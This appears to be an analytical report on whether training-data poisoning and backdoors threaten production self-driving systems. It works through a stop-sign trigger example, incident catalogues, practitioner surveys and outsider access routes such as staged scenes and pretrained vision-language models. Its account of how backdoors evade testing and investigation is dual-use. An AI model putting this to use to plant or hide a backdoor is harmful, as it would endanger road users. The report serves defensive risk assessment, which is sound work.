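# How plausible is training-data poisoning against production autonomous vehicles?

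## How driving systems are trained and what poisoning one would require

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds, changes or relabels some of the examples a machine-learning model learns from, so that the trained model fails in a way the attacker chose. Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems use such models to detect lanes, signs, pedestrians and other vehicles in sensor data. Researchers have planted such faults in driving models in the laboratory, but there appears to be no publicly confirmed case in a vehicle in commercial service.

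A production driving system is software that drives, or helps to drive, vehicles in commercial service. Some of these vehicles are robotaxis, which carry passengers with no human driver responsible. Others are consumer cars with driver assistance, which steer, brake or read signs while the person at the wheel remains responsible. On the industry's 0-to-5 scale of automation, Waymo puts its robotaxis at level 4 and driver assistance at level 2. (Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).) Tesla sells driver assistance to consumers and also runs robotaxis. The robotaxis too can send back recordings for training, according to Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*.

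Either kind of system works in stages. In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021), written for two EU bodies, Dede, Naydenov and colleagues divided the work into perception, which turns sensor data into objects, lanes and signs; planning, which picks a path; and control, which works the steering, throttle and brakes. They judged learned motion planners too immature for commercial cars. That judgement is out of date for robotaxis. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which a generative model proposes the vehicle's trajectories. Training data, including any faults in it, therefore affects more of the driving than it once did.

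### From a recorded scene to a released model

Suppose a car reaches a junction at dusk where a branch half hides the stop sign. The car detects the sign late and brakes hard. What happens to the car's recording of the event?

Fleet data are recordings that vehicles in use send back and that the developer selects for training. A recording therefore has to leave the car first. Waymo learns mostly from its own robotaxis. Recordings of human driving once supplied much of its training data, but its fully autonomous mileage now far exceeds the human driving it recorded. Teslas belong to their owners and by default process camera images on board. Tesla receives clips only if the owner has opted in to data sharing. In its *Customer Privacy Notice*, Tesla limits these clips to 30 seconds, promises not to link them to the owner or the car, and says they are used for learning to recognise things like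 lane lines, street signs and traffic lights.

Most driving teaches a model nothing new, so developers select which recordings to train on. A recording has no influence on the model unless it is selected, whatever it contains. Waymo runs an evaluation model, the Critic, over its driving logs to flag poor driving, and also draws on feedback from riders and local communities. The Critic would probably flag the hard braking at the half-hidden sign. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* says the company collects clips "only in limited scenarios".

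The recording is then labelled with what it shows, in this case with a box around the sign and the words "stop sign". People used to draw most of these boxes. Waymo now uses automatic labellers, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Tesla was moving the same way some years ago. Its Autopilot software director, Ashok Elluswamy, said in a presentation that the company employed many human labellers but had far more data than they could handle (CleanTechnica, *How Tesla's Autopilot Team Refines An Unfathomable Amount Of Data*, 2021). By 2023, according to AIwire, Tesla was combining clips from different cars into one reconstruction of a place and computing labels from it. This helps with the branch, since another car may have had a clear view of the sign. It may also make sabotage harder, because a single altered clip would have to match the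 clips from other cars.

For planning, Waymo generates better alternatives to the flagged behaviour and uses them as training labels. Here, a better alternative would be braking earlier and more gently.

Waymo first trains large "teacher" models, which are too big to run in a car, and then distils them into smaller "student" models that imitate them. It trained the part of its shared foundation model that handles unusual scenes using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and then fine-tuned that part on driving. Dede and colleagues already counted third-party pretrained models, which developers adapt after another organisation has trained them, as part of the car industry's supply chain.

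Waymo then validates the new model in its simulator, where it reports having driven billions of virtual miles (Waymo, 2026). The simulator replays the junction with other road users who react to the vehicle, and the Critic checks whether the new model brakes earlier. The model goes out to the fleet only when the company's safety framework, in Waymo's words, "confirms the absence of unreasonable risk". The fleet then drives past more half-hidden signs, and the cycle starts again.

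These are Waymo's descriptions of its own product. They establish the order of the steps but not how well any step would catch sabotage. Neither of the two posts mentions a check for deliberately altered data, though a developer would have reasons not to disclose one. According to the posts, the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model. If training had left that model unable to detect something, the Critic might miss it too.

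### Poisoning, backdoors and attacks on the finished system

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines data poisoning by what the attacker controls: a subset of the training data, into which he inserts samples or in which he modifies them. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, put it formally. The developer meant to train on a dataset D and in fact trains on

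D′ = D ∪ Δ, with |Δ| ≤ ε,

where Δ is the set of injected, altered or mislabelled samples and ε is the attacker's budget, the most samples he can tamper with. He chooses Δ to make the trained model err as badly as possible, either in general or on the inputs he cares about, while keeping D′ close enough to D to get past the developer's checks. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, or |Δ| / |D′|. If he tampers with 500 examples in a million, the rate is 0.05%.

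Alina Oprea, who co-wrote the previous edition of the NIST taxonomy, said in a NIST news release that controlling a few dozen training samples could be enough to poison an AI system, though she was speaking of AI systems in general. Waymo describes its data in exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and a few dozen clips in a collection of that size may have little effect.

A runtime attack changes what the finished system's sensors see and leaves the training data unaltered. NIST's example is a stop sign with added markings that make a vehicle read it as a speed limit sign. On the road, a runtime attack and a poisoning attack can look identical, since both can involve a sticker on a sign. A runtime attacker has to find a pattern that exploits a weakness the model already had. (A printed pattern designed for this purpose is an adversarial patch.) An attacker who poisons the training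 data might be able to choose almost any sticker, because the poisoned data trains the model to respond to it.

Some poisoning lowers a model's overall performance. For example, an attacker could flip labels at random until the detector, the part of perception that finds objects, missed far more stop signs. NIST notes that this may require poisoning a large percentage of the data and that the developer can usually detect it from standard performance metrics. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger can be an object, a pattern or a condition. NIST traces the idea to a 2017 experiment called BadNets, in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels so that the classifier learned to associate the patch with the wrong label.

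The backdoor is harder to notice than indiscriminate poisoning. To use invented numbers, suppose the developer tests a detector on 10,000 stop signs and a healthy model finds 9,900 of them, or 99%. After indiscriminate poisoning, the model finds only 9,400, and the developer investigates the drop. A backdoored model that fails only on signs with a yellow square still finds 9,900 if none of the test signs has one. Even if one did, and the healthy model would have found it, the score would fall only to 98.99%, and nobody would investigate. More testing of the same kind does not help much, because the developer would have to test the trigger itself, and only the attacker knows what it is.

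Relying on a trigger keeps a backdoor hidden but makes the attack harder to carry out. NIST points out that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the model receives in use. For a car, someone has to tamper with the dataset and then, perhaps many months later, arrange for the trigger to appear on a road.

An attacker may also be unable to control how the training data is labelled. This is the usual reason for clean-label poisoning, in which the altered examples keep their correct labels. NIST considers it more realistic to assume that the attacker cannot control the labels, and adds that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples. Anyone who could influence what a car records, but not how the automatic labeller labels it, would be limited to this kind of attack.

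### One marked stop sign, two vehicles

A running case makes the rest easier to follow. An attacker gets altered clips into a developer's training set. In each clip a stop sign carries a small yellow square, and the box that should mark the sign is missing. The detector learns that an octagon with a yellow square is background, like a tree or a wall. It goes on detecting ordinary stop signs as well as ever. After the model's release, the attacker sticks a yellow square on a real sign. (Treating the detector as a separate unit simplifies matters. Waymo has moved from many specialised models to fewer, larger ones, in which finding stop signs is one task among many.)

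The first vehicle is a consumer car with a feature like the one described in *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a section of Tesla's Model S manual. The feature works alongside Autosteer or adaptive cruise control, and the section does not cover Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more ambitious product. Ordinarily the car detects a stop sign, draws a red line on the driver's display where it will stop, and slows down. It relies mainly on its cameras, with help from GPS and map data, and Tesla warns that even the latest maps do not include every stop sign. If the marked sign is missing from the map, no red line appears and the car keeps its speed. The safeguard is then the driver, who can still see a stop sign with a small yellow square on it. Tesla tells drivers never to depend on the feature to decide whether to stop, but those who have watched it work a few hundred times may do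 so anyway.

The robotaxi has no driver to step in, but it has more sources of information. Waymo says its cameras read street signs, so its lidar (which measures the shape of the surroundings with laser pulses) and radar could only partly make up for a missed sign. They would still detect a truck crossing the junction. The vehicle also carries a detailed map. Waymo gives a temporary stop sign as an example of something the vehicle must detect as it drives, which suggests that permanent signs are already on the map.

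Finally, a separate validation layer in the robotaxi checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Whether this would help depends on where the layer gets its information about the sign. If the sign is on the map, the layer could reject a path that violates it, but if the layer relied on the same poisoned perception, it would miss the sign and treat the path as lawful. Waymo calls the layer independent but also writes that its foundation model produces signals for trajectory validation, so the separation may not be complete.

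### What must hold for harm to follow

For the yellow square to hurt anyone, all of the following must hold.

1. The attacker has write access: the ability to add, change or relabel data that the developer will use in training.
2. The altered examples pass the developer's data checks and make it through selection.
3. The model learns the link between the yellow square and the missing sign, despite all the ordinary signs in the dataset.
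4. The link lasts through distillation, retraining on newer data and validation, and is still there in the released version.
5. The failure in perception affects the whole vehicle. Neither the map, nor the other sensors, nor a validation layer, nor a driver makes up for the missed sign.
6. The trigger is present at the right moment: on a sign, in view of the camera, when failing to stop puts the vehicle in somebody's path.

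Call these conditions W, C, L, S, V and T. The chance that an attempt ends in harm is then a product of conditional probabilities:

P(harm | attempt) = P(W) × P(C | W) × P(L | W, C) × P(S | W, C, L) × P(V | W, C, L, S) × P(T | W, C, L, S, V)

Every term, including P(W), is conditional on someone attempting the attack, and its value can depend on who that is. An employee who can edit the training set probably also knows what the data checks look for, so P(C | W) is higher for the employee than for a stranger who has slipped a few clips into a public dataset. Multiplying six averages taken over all conceivable attackers would hide this difference, so it is better to calculate the product separately for each route into the data.

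Multiplying probabilities in this way can make any threat look remote if it is split into enough steps, each with a probability below one. The steps have to be real obstacles, and an attacker who clears one may find the next much easier. Repetition also helps the attacker, since one poisoned release may be running in thousands of cars. If each marked sign independently has a chance q of causing harm, the chance that at least one of n signs does so is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

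Whether poisoning is possible, how likely it is and whether it deserves priority over other threats are separate questions, but people often use evidence about one to answer another. Poisoning is possible if every term in the product is above zero for at least one attacker. A laboratory experiment can help to show this, but usually only for the learning step. How likely poisoning is depends on the size of the whole product and on whether anyone with the means would want to try. Its priority depends on how it compares with other threats. An attacker who can cause the same crash with a tin of paint has little reason to work on a dataset for a year, and a developer with a limited security budget has to consider what else the money could prevent. Still, a precaution against an unlikely attack can be worth taking if it is cheap enough.

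## What the incident record shows, and how much its silence proves

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Poisoning has its own heading there, so a poisoned car would be an obvious candidate for inclusion. But none of the first 53 case studies, which MITRE entered between October 2020 and March 2026, targets a vehicle. Of those 53, 15 are incidents and 38 are exercises, and in most of the exercises researchers attacked a system to show that the attack was possible.

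This result covers only those 53 ATLAS cases. A case missing from ATLAS could still appear in the AI Incident Database, the OECD's incident monitor, US crash and recall files, federal crash investigations or the press. ATLAS may also be a poor source for incidents involving cars. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the MITRE group behind much of its recent growth, reports more than 20 new case studies from a project that expanded the catalogue's coverage of language models and AI agents.

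Two of the 15 incidents are poisoning cases, and neither involves a vehicle or other moving machine. A third incident comes close to poisoning. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had misconfigured its code repository so that anyone could register an account, and an outside researcher found the keys to storage holding 70,000 video samples. MITRE notes that someone with access to training data could make the finished model misclassify whatever they liked, but it does not report that anyone altered the data.

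The number of real attacks is easy to overstate. For example, the security company Trend Micro submitted a case to ATLAS that it calls a "real-world data poisoning attack". According to MITRE, Trend Micro's researchers found over 8,000 private stores of packaged software exposed on the internet. About 70% of the stores let outsiders write to them, and together they held more than 1,000 AI models. MITRE classes the case as an exercise, because outsiders could have tampered with finished models but nobody is known to have done so.

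### Tay and VirusTotal

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a young woman's speech and was supposed to learn from its conversations, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a University of Texas teaching case. MITRE attributes the attack to users of the message board 4chan. They sent Tay racist and abusive tweets and heavily used a "repeat after me" command that forced it to repeat whatever they typed. Tay counts as a poisoning case because its conversations also served as its training data. By MITRE's account, it began to use the same language on people who had done nothing to prompt it. Repetition on command would not count as poisoning, since a program that learned nothing could do it. Microsoft shut Tay down within 24 hours. The problem was easy to notice because Tay's output was public and appalling.

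The VirusTotal case of 2020 took some investigation to uncover. VirusTotal is a service where people share suspicious files, which antivirus companies use to improve their products. A research team at McAfee, one of those companies, noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Many samples had arrived within a short time. Their text strings were equivalent, their code was 74% to 98% similar, and all had the same compile time. Someone had used a tool called metame to create many mutated versions of a single original file.

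According to the original case record, *added VirusTotal case-study* by Christiaan Beek of McAfee, most of the mutated ransomware samples would not run. Several antivirus vendors still classified them as the ransomware. Beek describes the vendors' machine-learning dataset as poisoned, and the AI Vulnerability Database, AVID (2023), files the case under "ingest poisoning". MITRE lists the culprit as unknown and gives no example of a detection model that failed afterwards. The case is good evidence that a stranger can get bad data into a shared dataset, but weaker evidence that the data did any damage.

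Both attacks used a channel anyone could write to. Tay's attackers could also read its replies and adjust what they sent. A vehicle developer's pipeline is much more closed. The attacker cannot see what happens to his clips after they leave the car, and he learns whether the attack worked only when a finished vehicle encounters his trigger.

Keeping driving datasets private also makes an attack harder to discover from outside. Ordinary Twitter users saw what Tay wrote, and McAfee could see what people were uploading to VirusTotal even though it did not run the service. Only the developer and its suppliers can look inside a private driving dataset, so an attack on one could be noticed by far fewer people.

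The two known cases were also easy to notice. Tay's attackers wanted everyone to see the result, and whoever flooded VirusTotal did not bother to vary the compile time. Neither attack planted a backdoor. An attacker who fed in 500 altered clips over a year, from different cars in different cities, would cause no sudden rise for anyone to investigate. Catalogues contain the attacks that people notice, so we can infer little from Tay and VirusTotal about how common hidden attacks are.

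### What practitioners have met

Companies can keep incidents private, so it helps to ask their employees. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners anonymously, and 24 of them (17.3%) said they had encountered a circumvention of an AI system or workflow.

Most of the 24 descriptions turned out not to be identifiable attacks on machine learning:

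| What the respondent described | Replies | Share of the 139 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing clear enough to classify | 9 | 6.5% |
| A data breach | 6 | 4.3% |
| An ordinary security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 | 2.8% |
| A runtime attack on a model | 3 | 2.1% |
| Poisoning | 2 | 1.4% |

One of the two poisoning replies mentions only "ML systems being retrained to provide false outputs". The other describes labellers at a partner company who feared automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

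Two of the three runtime replies describe image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that led to dangerous path planning. Grosse and colleagues counted these as attacks, but the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. If the respondents were right, the survey found three attacks on machine learning, none of them on a vehicle.

Another respondent recalled "something kind of like a poisoning attack". A badly configured filter had made one family of malware so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. To an outsider, this would have looked much like the VirusTotal case.

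The 1.4% figure represents two cases in 139, which would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 5% if the sample had been random. But Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and partly through online groups. One of these groups was devoted to defending models against attack, and its members may be more likely than most people to have seen one. The survey might also undercount attacks, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge, because 35 of the respondents were academics with no industry experience. The largest fields were healthcare (12.9%) and IT security (10.8%). The question had no time limit, so 1.4% is not an annual rate.

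A deeper problem with self-reports is that they include only what respondents noticed, interpreted as an attack and were willing to report. A successful backdoor goes unnoticed, so its victims would not report it. The survey shows that a few practitioners believe they have encountered poisoning, but it cannot set an upper limit on how common poisoning is.

Newer counts are larger but mostly measure other things. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) lists the main databases with their sizes as of July 2026. The OECD's monitor has more than 16,600 entries, and the AI Incident Database and AVID have more than 1,500 each. All three mix attacks on AI with ethical failures and with people using AI to do harm. Most such databases also rely on press reports instead of reports from the organisations affected, so they omit whatever the press missed. The same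 list gives 31 case studies for MITRE, but the July 2026 edition of MITRE's ATLAS has at least 54.

There may be few incidents to find. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) contrasts the extensive academic literature on attacking AI with the relatively few documented incidents in operation. It attributes the difference to attackers' overwhelming preference for phishing, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers, which are cheaper and more reliable than sophisticated attacks on a model. That is a reason to think the lack of reported incidents partly reflects a lack of attacks. But the explanation rests on studies of detected incidents, and it concerns AI in general rather than autonomous vehicles in particular.

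### Would anyone recognise a poisoned car?

Suppose the yellow-square attack works, and a robotaxi drives past the marked stop sign and hits a car crossing the junction.

Since 2021, the US road safety regulator (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or driver assistance was in use. The form covers the time and place, the vehicle's speed and movement, the weather, the road, the injuries and what happened, but not the data used to train the model. Bieringer and colleagues class reporting schemes for autonomous-vehicle accidents as non-security schemes, concerned with malfunctions. If poisoned training data caused a vehicle to miss a stop sign and crash, the report might record that it failed to stop for the sign in dry conditions at 28 miles an hour, much as it would if glare had hidden the sign.

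The developer can go further, because it has the recording. When its engineers replay the scene, the detector misses the sign again because the square sticker is still in the picture. If one of them thinks to erase the sticker, the detector finds the sign, and the engineers have reason to suspect the sticker. This is not yet evidence of poisoning, because an untampered model might fail on the same sticker.

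The engineers now have to search the training set for other stop signs with yellow squares and notice that the boxes are missing. Then they have to work out whether a person removed the boxes or an automatic labeller failed on those clips. Every stage has an innocent explanation, which will be right in most investigations, so an engineer who accepts it and stops looking is behaving sensibly.

The company may not need to investigate that far. The usual remedy for a missed sign is to add the recording to the training set with the correct label and retrain, which might weaken or remove the backdoor. The company would then close the case as a perception error without knowing there had been an attack.

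Poisoning is even less likely to be recognized in a consumer car with driver assistance. The driver is responsible for stopping, so if the car runs a stop sign, the police have an obvious explanation in driver error. The manufacturer may also have fewer recordings to replay. Tesla, for example, takes training clips only from owners who have opted in. A robotaxi operator has no driver to blame and has its own recordings, so it has both a reason and the means to investigate.

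If five cars missed signs with yellow squares in the same month, someone would probably connect the incidents. If an attacker had used the trigger only once, investigators would see a single anomaly with no pattern, and if the attacker had not used it yet, there would be no incident to investigate.

Even fairly conspicuous intrusions can take a long time to surface. In a case that MITRE calls ShadowRay, unknown attackers exploited exposed servers running Ray, a program for managing AI workloads, for at least seven months before researchers revealed the campaign. The attackers were using up other people's computing power, which shows on a bill, whereas a dormant backdoor would add no such charge. Pustozerova and colleagues, writing about AI agents, warn that the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone recognises a slow compromise, so the evidence may be gone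 by the time anyone looks.

### Who would have to disclose it

Even if the engineers established that someone had poisoned the data, the public might not hear of it. Bieringer and colleagues know of no established procedure for reporting AI security incidents. Their scheme for describing such incidents became the basis of a standard at ETSI, a European standards body, but a common format does not require anyone to report.

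MITRE also runs a sharing scheme, which *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes as a way for trusted contributors to exchange protected and anonymised data about real incidents. The scheme may well bring in cases that companies would otherwise hide. But because the data is protected, a vehicle developer could report a poisoning responsibly without the case appearing in the public record. The 15 organisations that worked with MITRE on the project include banks, security firms and Microsoft, but no carmaker or robotaxi operator.

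The EU AI Act may add little to the incident record. Its Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues say this duty starts on 2 August 2026, but later amendments postponed the underlying requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Act also leaves most requirements for motor vehicles to the EU's separate vehicle-approval law, so Article 73 may not apply to a car whose AI was trained on poisoned data.

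A safety recall would be public, but it might not reveal the attack. The recall notice could read "The software may fail to detect some stop signs," which would accurately describe the defect whether or not the developer had found the cause.

Attacks that the developer catches early are the least visible in the incident record. Under the definition that Bieringer and colleagues use, an AI security incident must lead to harm, for example to people, property or critical infrastructure. If a developer finds 500 doctored clips and deletes them before training, the attack does not count as an incident.

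### What the silence is worth

The value of silence as evidence depends on how likely an attack would have been to break it. Let A be the event that at least one poisoned driving model has reached vehicles in commercial service. Let d be the chance that, if A happened, the public would know by now. If A did not happen, there is nothing to report and silence is certain (ignoring false alarms). If A did happen, the probability of silence is 1 − d. Bayes' rule then gives

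odds of A after silence = odds of A before × (1 − d).

Take a prior probability of 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. If d is 0.2, the odds fall to 0.111 × 0.8 = 0.089, a probability of about 8%. If d is 0.9, they fall to 0.011, or about 1%. Other starting points behave in the same way:

| Probability of a past attack before considering the silence | After silence, d = 0.2 | After silence, d = 0.5 | After silence, d = 0.9 |
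|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9.1% |

All of these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured d, and the 10% is only there to make the arithmetic concrete.

We can still estimate d roughly by multiplying the chance that someone recognises the attack by the chance that the news then gets out. For a robotaxi, one might guess 0.5 and 0.4, which gives 0.2. For a consumer car, where the driver is likely to take the blame, guesses of 0.2 and 0.4 give 0.08, and the lack of reports then lowers a 10% prior only to 9.3%. For d to reach 0.9, both chances would have to be about 0.95. That is believable for an attack that the attacker announces, or for a string of identical crashes. It is hard to believe for one quiet backdoor, because engineers would have to rule out many innocent explanations and few people would need to be told what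 they found.

Finding no cases in ATLAS is weaker evidence than finding none anywhere, since a case could be public without MITRE having written it up. If ATLAS includes half of all public cases, then d = 0.9 becomes 0.45 for anyone relying on ATLAS alone, and the 10% prior falls only to about 6%. A thorough search of crash files, recalls and the press would be worth the trouble if d is high, but if d is 0.2, even a perfect search that found nothing would leave the probability at 8%.

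The absence of publicly reported attacks is stronger evidence against many attacks than against one. If ten attacks had happened and each independently had a 20% chance of becoming public, the chance that all ten stayed hidden would be 0.8^10, or about 11%. For twenty attacks, it would be about 1%. But the assumption of independence is doubtful. If no developer looks for poisoning, twenty attacks could stay hidden almost as easily as one.

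So anyone who thinks a past attack very unlikely should have a reason other than the lack of headlines. For a quiet backdoor, the estimate depends mostly on the prior probability of an attack, and a defensible prior has to start from who could get altered data into a developer's training set.

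## What an outsider could reach: public data, fleet recordings and pretrained models

An outsider is someone who works for neither the vehicle developer nor any of its suppliers, including the vendors that label its recordings. An outsider could still try to influence training by tampering with public data that the developer downloads, staging scenes in front of cars that send back recordings, or planting a fault in a pretrained model that the developer adapts.

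The most useful figures on outside access come from a second survey by Grosse's team, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), which asked 271 AI practitioners which parts of their systems third parties could access. Of these, 71.6% said their training data was not accessible, and 6.6% (about 18 people) said it was. Only 4.7% also let third parties submit inputs to the finished model, which an attacker must do to trigger a backdoor.

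For a car, this extra requirement excludes almost nobody, because anyone who can reach a stop sign can put a sticker on it. The 6.6% is therefore more relevant, but it may not describe carmakers well. Only 9.2% of respondents, about 25 people, worked for carmakers or their suppliers, and Grosse and colleagues left differences between industries for later work. They also asked only about third parties, so a company where 200 employees could edit the training set would still count as closed.

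Training data that outsiders cannot access may still have come from public sources. Among respondents with inaccessible training data, 47.1% used no public data, but at least 42% got 1% or more of their data from public sources, and 10% got more than three quarters. Restricting access to the database does not help if the data was already poisoned when the company downloaded it. Companies with more mature AI projects tended to use less public data, though the correlation was weak (−0.24). A developer with its own fleet probably resembles these companies.

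### Public driving data

An outsider can download a public dataset without being able to change it. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also develops driving software, offers the public 1,727 hours of driving recordings from 25 countries. They include some of the data used to develop Alpamayo 1, a driving model that NVIDIA also gives away. To poison these recordings, an outsider would have to break into the account that hosts them, or circulate a doctored copy and hope that a developer uses it.

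An outsider who downloads the data can study where the cameras sit and what an ordinary clip looks like. That would help him make altered clips that pass a developer's checks, but he still needs a way to get them into the developer's training data.

There is little evidence that production driving systems learn from public driving datasets. Waymo describes training on recordings from its own cars. According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), released with an open driving model, NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of curated proprietary recordings. Academic researchers rely much more on shared datasets, so an attack on one of them could corrupt much research without affecting any car on the road.

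If a developer added all 1,727 of NVIDIA's public hours to 80,000 private hours of its own, the public data would make up 2.1% of the total. An attacker who altered 1% of the public data, about 17 hours, would reach a poisoning rate of 0.02%. Researchers have usually assumed much higher rates. Of 32 backdoor papers that Grosse and colleagues compared with their survey, 20 altered 10–30% of the training data. To reach even 10% here, the attacker would have to alter more than 8,000 hours, nearly five times the whole public dataset.

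A low overall rate makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. It somewhat understates the attacker's influence, because a backdoor for stop signs competes mainly with other examples of stop signs. If stop signs appeared in only 1% of the footage, the same 17 hours would be about 2% of the relevant examples. The other 12 papers altered less than 10% of the data, and Grosse and colleagues mention work on object detection that assumed less than 3%.

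Public video could also reach training data through simulation. Waymo built its simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind "world model" that generates scenes and how they unfold. The simulator can turn ordinary dashcam or phone footage into a simulated drive, including the lidar readings a Waymo car would have recorded. Waymo also trains its driving software in simulation, so a doctored video could in principle become training data. Waymo's examples are drives through places like Norway and Death Valley, and it does not say that it accepts footage from outsiders or trains on the converted drives.

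### Scenes staged for the fleet

Planting something in fleet recordings is easy by comparison. Someone who sticks a yellow square on a stop sign along a busy robotaxi route can expect cars to record it soon, even without access to the company's systems. They have much less control over what happens to the recordings afterward.

The developer first decides which recordings to keep. KE:SAI thinks NVIDIA probably selected its 80,000 hours from more than a million, which would mean it kept less than 8%. At that rate, random selection would keep fewer than 40 of an attacker's 500 staged clips. Selection is not random, and an attacker could improve the odds by staging something difficult, since Waymo looks for driving that its Critic flags as interesting or problematic. But engineers are also most likely to examine clips that were selected because something went wrong.

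Labelling is a bigger obstacle. A person on the pavement can put the yellow square from the running example on a stop sign, but he cannot remove the sign's bounding box from the training labels. If the labeller marks the sign correctly, the clip teaches the detector that a stop sign with a yellow square is still a stop sign, which makes the attacker's trigger less likely to work.

The attacker could also try to fool the automatic labeller with a pattern that makes it miss the sign. But the labeller can use the whole recording, including the later frames in which the sign is large and clear, and it may have recordings from other cars. A pattern strong enough to fool the labeller might well fool the smaller model in the car too, in which case the attacker could skip the poisoning and put the pattern on a sign.

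Systems that learn by copying human drivers are a partial exception, because the driver's action is the label. NVIDIA says the models behind its driver assistance capture human behaviour across millions of real scenarios, but it does not say whether customers were among the drivers. If they were, an owner could repeatedly drive past marked signs without stopping, which would supply both the trigger and the wrong response. The owner would have to do this often enough to affect the model, and the clips would have to be selected for training. Outsiders have less opportunity to do this to Waymo, because its cars now learn mostly from their own driving.

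Privacy protections could make a dishonest owner's clips harder to track down. If a Tesla engineer found one suspicious clip, the company's promise not to link clips to owners or cars might prevent her from finding the other 200 from the same person.

Gupta and Passerone list a more direct method, in which the attacker intercepts data on its way from the car to the developer. The attacker could then alter the recording itself, though a labeller would still process it afterwards. Their review covers possible attacks, so it is not evidence that anyone has done this to a production fleet. Encrypting and signing each upload in the car should stop most attempts, unless the attacker has also broken into the car's computer.

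### Poisoning with honest labels

Staged scenes can be harmful even when they are correctly labelled, because a model can learn from anything in the picture that tends to appear with the label, including things unrelated to it. Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues exploited this in *Bait and Switch* (2020) without altering the traffic lights, the labels or the files.

They trained a traffic-light classifier in CARLA, a driving simulator, using a virtual town with 24 lights. The classifier scored 99.6% there but only 65.5% in a second town with 37 lights, so they retrained it in the second town. Retraining on clean data raised its score there to 98.3%.

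For the attack, Patel and colleagues put electronic billboards beside some of the lights in the second town. During retraining, a billboard showed a dog when its light was green, a cat when it was red and a fish when it was yellow. An honest human labeller would have labelled every light correctly, but the classifier still learned to rely partly on the animals. They then switched the pictures around and tested the classifier again, with the billboards at the same lights as in training and in different places.

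| Lights with billboards in training | Share of the town's 37 lights | Accuracy, same places | Accuracy, different places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 77% | 85% |
| 5 | 14% | 69% | 75% |
| 9 | 24% | 64% | 73% |
| 18 | 49% | 62% | 63% |
| 37 | 100% | 34% | not applicable |

With nine billboards, the classifier did slightly worse at those lights than it had before any retraining in the town. Retraining only part of the classifier gave some protection. With 18 billboards, accuracy was 74% when Patel and colleagues retrained about a fifth of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 62% when they retrained all of them.

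The table shows how often the classifier was wrong, but not how dangerous its mistakes were. In the test as described, a green light appeared beside the cat, which the classifier had learned to associate with red, and a red light appeared beside the fish, which it had learned to associate with yellow. Many of the errors could therefore be the kind that would make a car stop at a green light, which is a nuisance and sometimes a hazard but much less serious than driving through a red one. The test also covered only a classifier, not a whole vehicle with a map and other safeguards.

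Waymo's cars do not appear to retrain their own models while driving, which is one possible meaning of "fine-tuned online", the paper's description of its classifier. Waymo trains each new version centrally before releasing it. Tesla collects clips from its cars, which suggests that it also trains centrally, though its cars could still do some adaptation on board.

Central training does not remove the weakness, however. Patel and colleagues assumed that people labelled recordings from road tests, and a classifier trained at headquarters on a batch of recordings could learn the same false association. A large fleet is protected mainly because the poisoned recordings would be a tiny share of its training data. In the experiment, all the retraining data came from one small town, so three billboards affected 8% of the lights. If a developer trained on 10,000 lights across many cities, three billboards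 would affect 0.03% of them. The experiment is more worrying for a developer that fine-tunes a model on one new city shortly before opening there, especially if it announces the city in advance.

The billboards also had to change with the lights. Someone could do this by buying advertising space and detecting the light's state with a camera, but it would be expensive, conspicuous and hard to keep up for as long as the developer was collecting data.

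### Pretrained models

Developers increasingly start from a model already pretrained on broad data. Many of these are vision-language models, which take in both images and text. A vision-language-action model also produces a path for the vehicle. Pretrained models give an outsider a new way to attempt poisoning, because a fault in the starting model could reach the car without anyone altering the developer's own recordings.

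The pretrained models Waymo starts from, including Gemini, come from within Alphabet, which owns both Waymo and Google. The part of the driving model trained using Gemini can prompt the car to turn around or take another route when a vehicle is on fire ahead, even if the lane beside it is clear. A second part, which combines camera, lidar and radar data, handles quick reactions. Passengers in some Waymo vehicles can also talk to Gemini, but Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) describes that assistant as entirely independent of the driving software, so what passengers tell it should not affect the driving.

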